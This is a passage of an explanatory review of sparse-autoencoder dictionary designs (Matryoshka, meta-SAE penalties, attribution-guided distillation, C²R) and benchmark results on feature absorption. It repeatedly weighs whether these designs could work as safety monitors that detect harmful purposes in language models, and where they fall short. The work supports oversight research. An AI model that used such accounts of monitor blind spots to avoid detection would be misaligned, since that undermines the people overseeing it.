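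These are all proxy scores. Bussmann and colleagues did not test a Matryoshka dictionary as a safety monitor, on unfamiliar inputs or on withheld combinations. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Google DeepMind trained its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models with a Matryoshka loss. In these dictionaries, among others, adding an adjective switched off many of a noun's latents, so the Matryoshka loss doesn't make latents stable in every context.

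### A test with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial activations, like the toy models but on a much larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average activation contains 34 of them. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 four-level trees, from general to specific, as with animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature below the top level can appear only with its parent, and two features with the same parent never appear together.

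The benchmark also encourages absorption by making a specific feature's strength rise and fall with its parent's, so one latent can represent both features with little error. Peng and colleagues could rule out absorption partly because they assumed that the two strengths vary freely.

The researchers trained dictionaries of five designs, each with 4,096 latents. They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent's firing predicted the presence of that feature.

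| Design | Detecting features | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | In between | In between |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Poor | Poor |

Logistic regression probes had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, with a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 96.8%. They had an advantage over the dictionaries because they had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature. But the comparison also favours the dictionaries in one way, because their score of 0.88 is an average over latents and a feature without a latent doesn't lower it. Someone looking for a particular feature could therefore get a lower F1 than 0.88.

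Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts what each explains before choosing the next. This resembles the sparse coding that worked well on withheld combinations when it had the true dictionary. Here matching pursuit had to learn the dictionary, and its extra flexibility seems to have hurt. As superposition increased, its reconstructions improved but its latents matched the true features less well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise concluded that learning the directions is the main obstacle.

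### What the known features rule out

Several explanations for the weakness of SAE probes, including faulty labels, don't apply here. Every feature is a direction, and the probes don't have to match a human concept to a slightly different one inside a model. Superposition doesn't hide the features either, since the linear probes had an average AUC of 0.9999.

Most of these designs have encoders that could detect the features, but training without labels doesn't find suitable weights. A latent with a threshold is a linear classifier, so copying the 4,096 probes into the encoder of an ordinary dictionary would make its latents detect the features as well as the probes do.

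The benchmark doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. The dictionaries were deliberately given only a quarter as many latents as there are features, because dictionaries for real models are probably too small as well. Hedging could therefore explain much of the gap, and absorption could explain some of it. L0 matters too, since raising it increased recall and lowered precision, as in Gemma 2. Stronger correlations between features reduced the F1 only slightly.

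The benchmark also doesn't show how large the gap is in real models, where some features may not be directions and nobody knows how many features there are or how they are related. Its rarest features are meant to appear about once in 2,000 activations, while a harmful purpose might appear once in 100,000 tokens or less often. Nothing in its family trees is quite like a harmful purpose, which must appear with a substance or target but can appear with any of hundreds of them. The benchmark measures detection directly, but it tests the dictionaries on the same kind of data they trained on, so it gives little evidence of how well a monitor would work on new kinds of input.

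### A penalty on latents that can be broken down

Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to break down the Einstein latent after training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the meta-SAE alongside the main dictionary and penalizes latents that it can rebuild easily. If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder direction $d_i$, the penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

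This is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and close to 0 when it is poor, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Training alternates between the two networks. It moves the main dictionary's directions away from what the meta-SAE can rebuild, then adapts the meta-SAE to the new directions.

Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main dictionary and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. Compared with an ordinary dictionary, the best setting had these effects:

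- The average strength of the correlation between two latents' firing fell by 7.5%.
- A score for how well descriptions predict a latent's behaviour rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1.
- The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

Only 51.6% of the latents had a better description score than their counterparts in the ordinary dictionary, so the typical improvement was small. On Gemma 2 9B, the description score rose by a similar 8.6%, but Levinson treats that result as provisional because the dictionaries had not finished training.

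In principle, the penalty should discourage absorption, because an absorbing latent contains part of a direction that other latents also use. But the correlation score can't confirm this. In the four-feature example, the correlation between the general and specific latents is 0.40 without absorption. With absorption, they never fire together, and the correlation is −0.11. Levinson averages absolute correlations, so this pair adds less to the score with absorption than without it.

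Levinson's examples also concern a different problem, in which one latent mixes unrelated meanings. An ordinary dictionary had one latent for "cookies" that covered both food and web browsers, and joint training separated the two meanings. Joint training also replaced a single latent for "let" with three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. Separating mixed meanings is useful, but a monitor for a general concept has the opposite problem if the concept is spread over many latents. Levinson did not test absorption or monitoring.

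### Keeping latents that affect the model's predictions

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a trained Matryoshka dictionary and look for latents that remain useful when training starts again. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Score the latents in the smallest nested dictionary by how much they affect the language model's next-word predictions.
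2. Keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, and call it the core.
3. Train a new dictionary in which the encoder directions of the core stay fixed and everything else starts afresh.
4. Repeat, and after the last round keep only the latents selected in both of the last two rounds.

After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents remained. New dictionaries trained around this core matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on several SAEBench tests, especially absorption and RAVEL. The core latents could fire without counting towards the sparsity limit, which might explain some of the gain, but a version that did count them showed similar trends. As a check, the researchers tried a core of random directions, and the dictionaries almost stopped using it during training.

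The drawbacks are that the method needs seven training runs and that latent descriptions become much less accurate at the lowest L0 values. The scoring rule also suits rare safety concepts poorly. It measures each latent's effect on many tokens and takes a high percentile; the suggested value is the 99th. At that setting, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of the tokens scores zero, however important it is when it does fire. A latent for harmful purposes would almost certainly be too rare to enter the core.

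Martin-Linares and Ling did not test their dictionaries as monitors. Fixed encoder directions would be convenient for a monitor, since a chosen latent would keep detecting the same thing after retraining. Its threshold would still need checking, because the procedure retrains the encoder's biases.

### Comparing latents across many inputs

A newer method tries to reduce absorption without the Matryoshka design's loss in reconstruction. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, argue that absorption occurs because the usual sparsity rules look at one input at a time. Their penalty compares each latent with the latent whose decoder direction is most similar, and looks at their values over a whole batch of inputs. Up to a constant, the penalty for latents $i$ and $j$ is

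$$\cos^2(d_i, d_j)\,\big(r_i + r_j\big), \qquad r_i = \sqrt{\text{average of } f_i(x)^2 \text{ over the batch}}$$

The formula counts only positive cosines. Applied to the four-feature example, it gives:

| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of latent values (L1) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| $r_0 + r_1$ | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Squared cosine | 0 | 0.5 |
| New penalty | 0 | 0.38 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty, while the new penalty is zero for separate latents. The new penalty also penalizes composed latents such as "blue square" and "blue triangle", because their directions are similar.

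Jin and colleagues trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. With the new penalty, BatchTopK dictionaries had less absorption and splitting than ordinary ones, and less than OrtSAE, which directly penalizes similar decoder directions. Reconstruction did not get worse. The Matryoshka design still had the lowest absorption, but it was the only one whose reconstructions noticeably harmed the language model's predictions. The new penalty also reduced absorption on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

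The RAVEL score, however, was about the same as for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, so less absorption on first letters did not make it easier to change one attribute of a city or person without changing the others. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress different concepts whose directions happen to be similar. This could matter for safety, where a monitor may need to distinguish making a poison from treating someone who has swallowed it. They tested the method only on benchmarks, not as a monitor.
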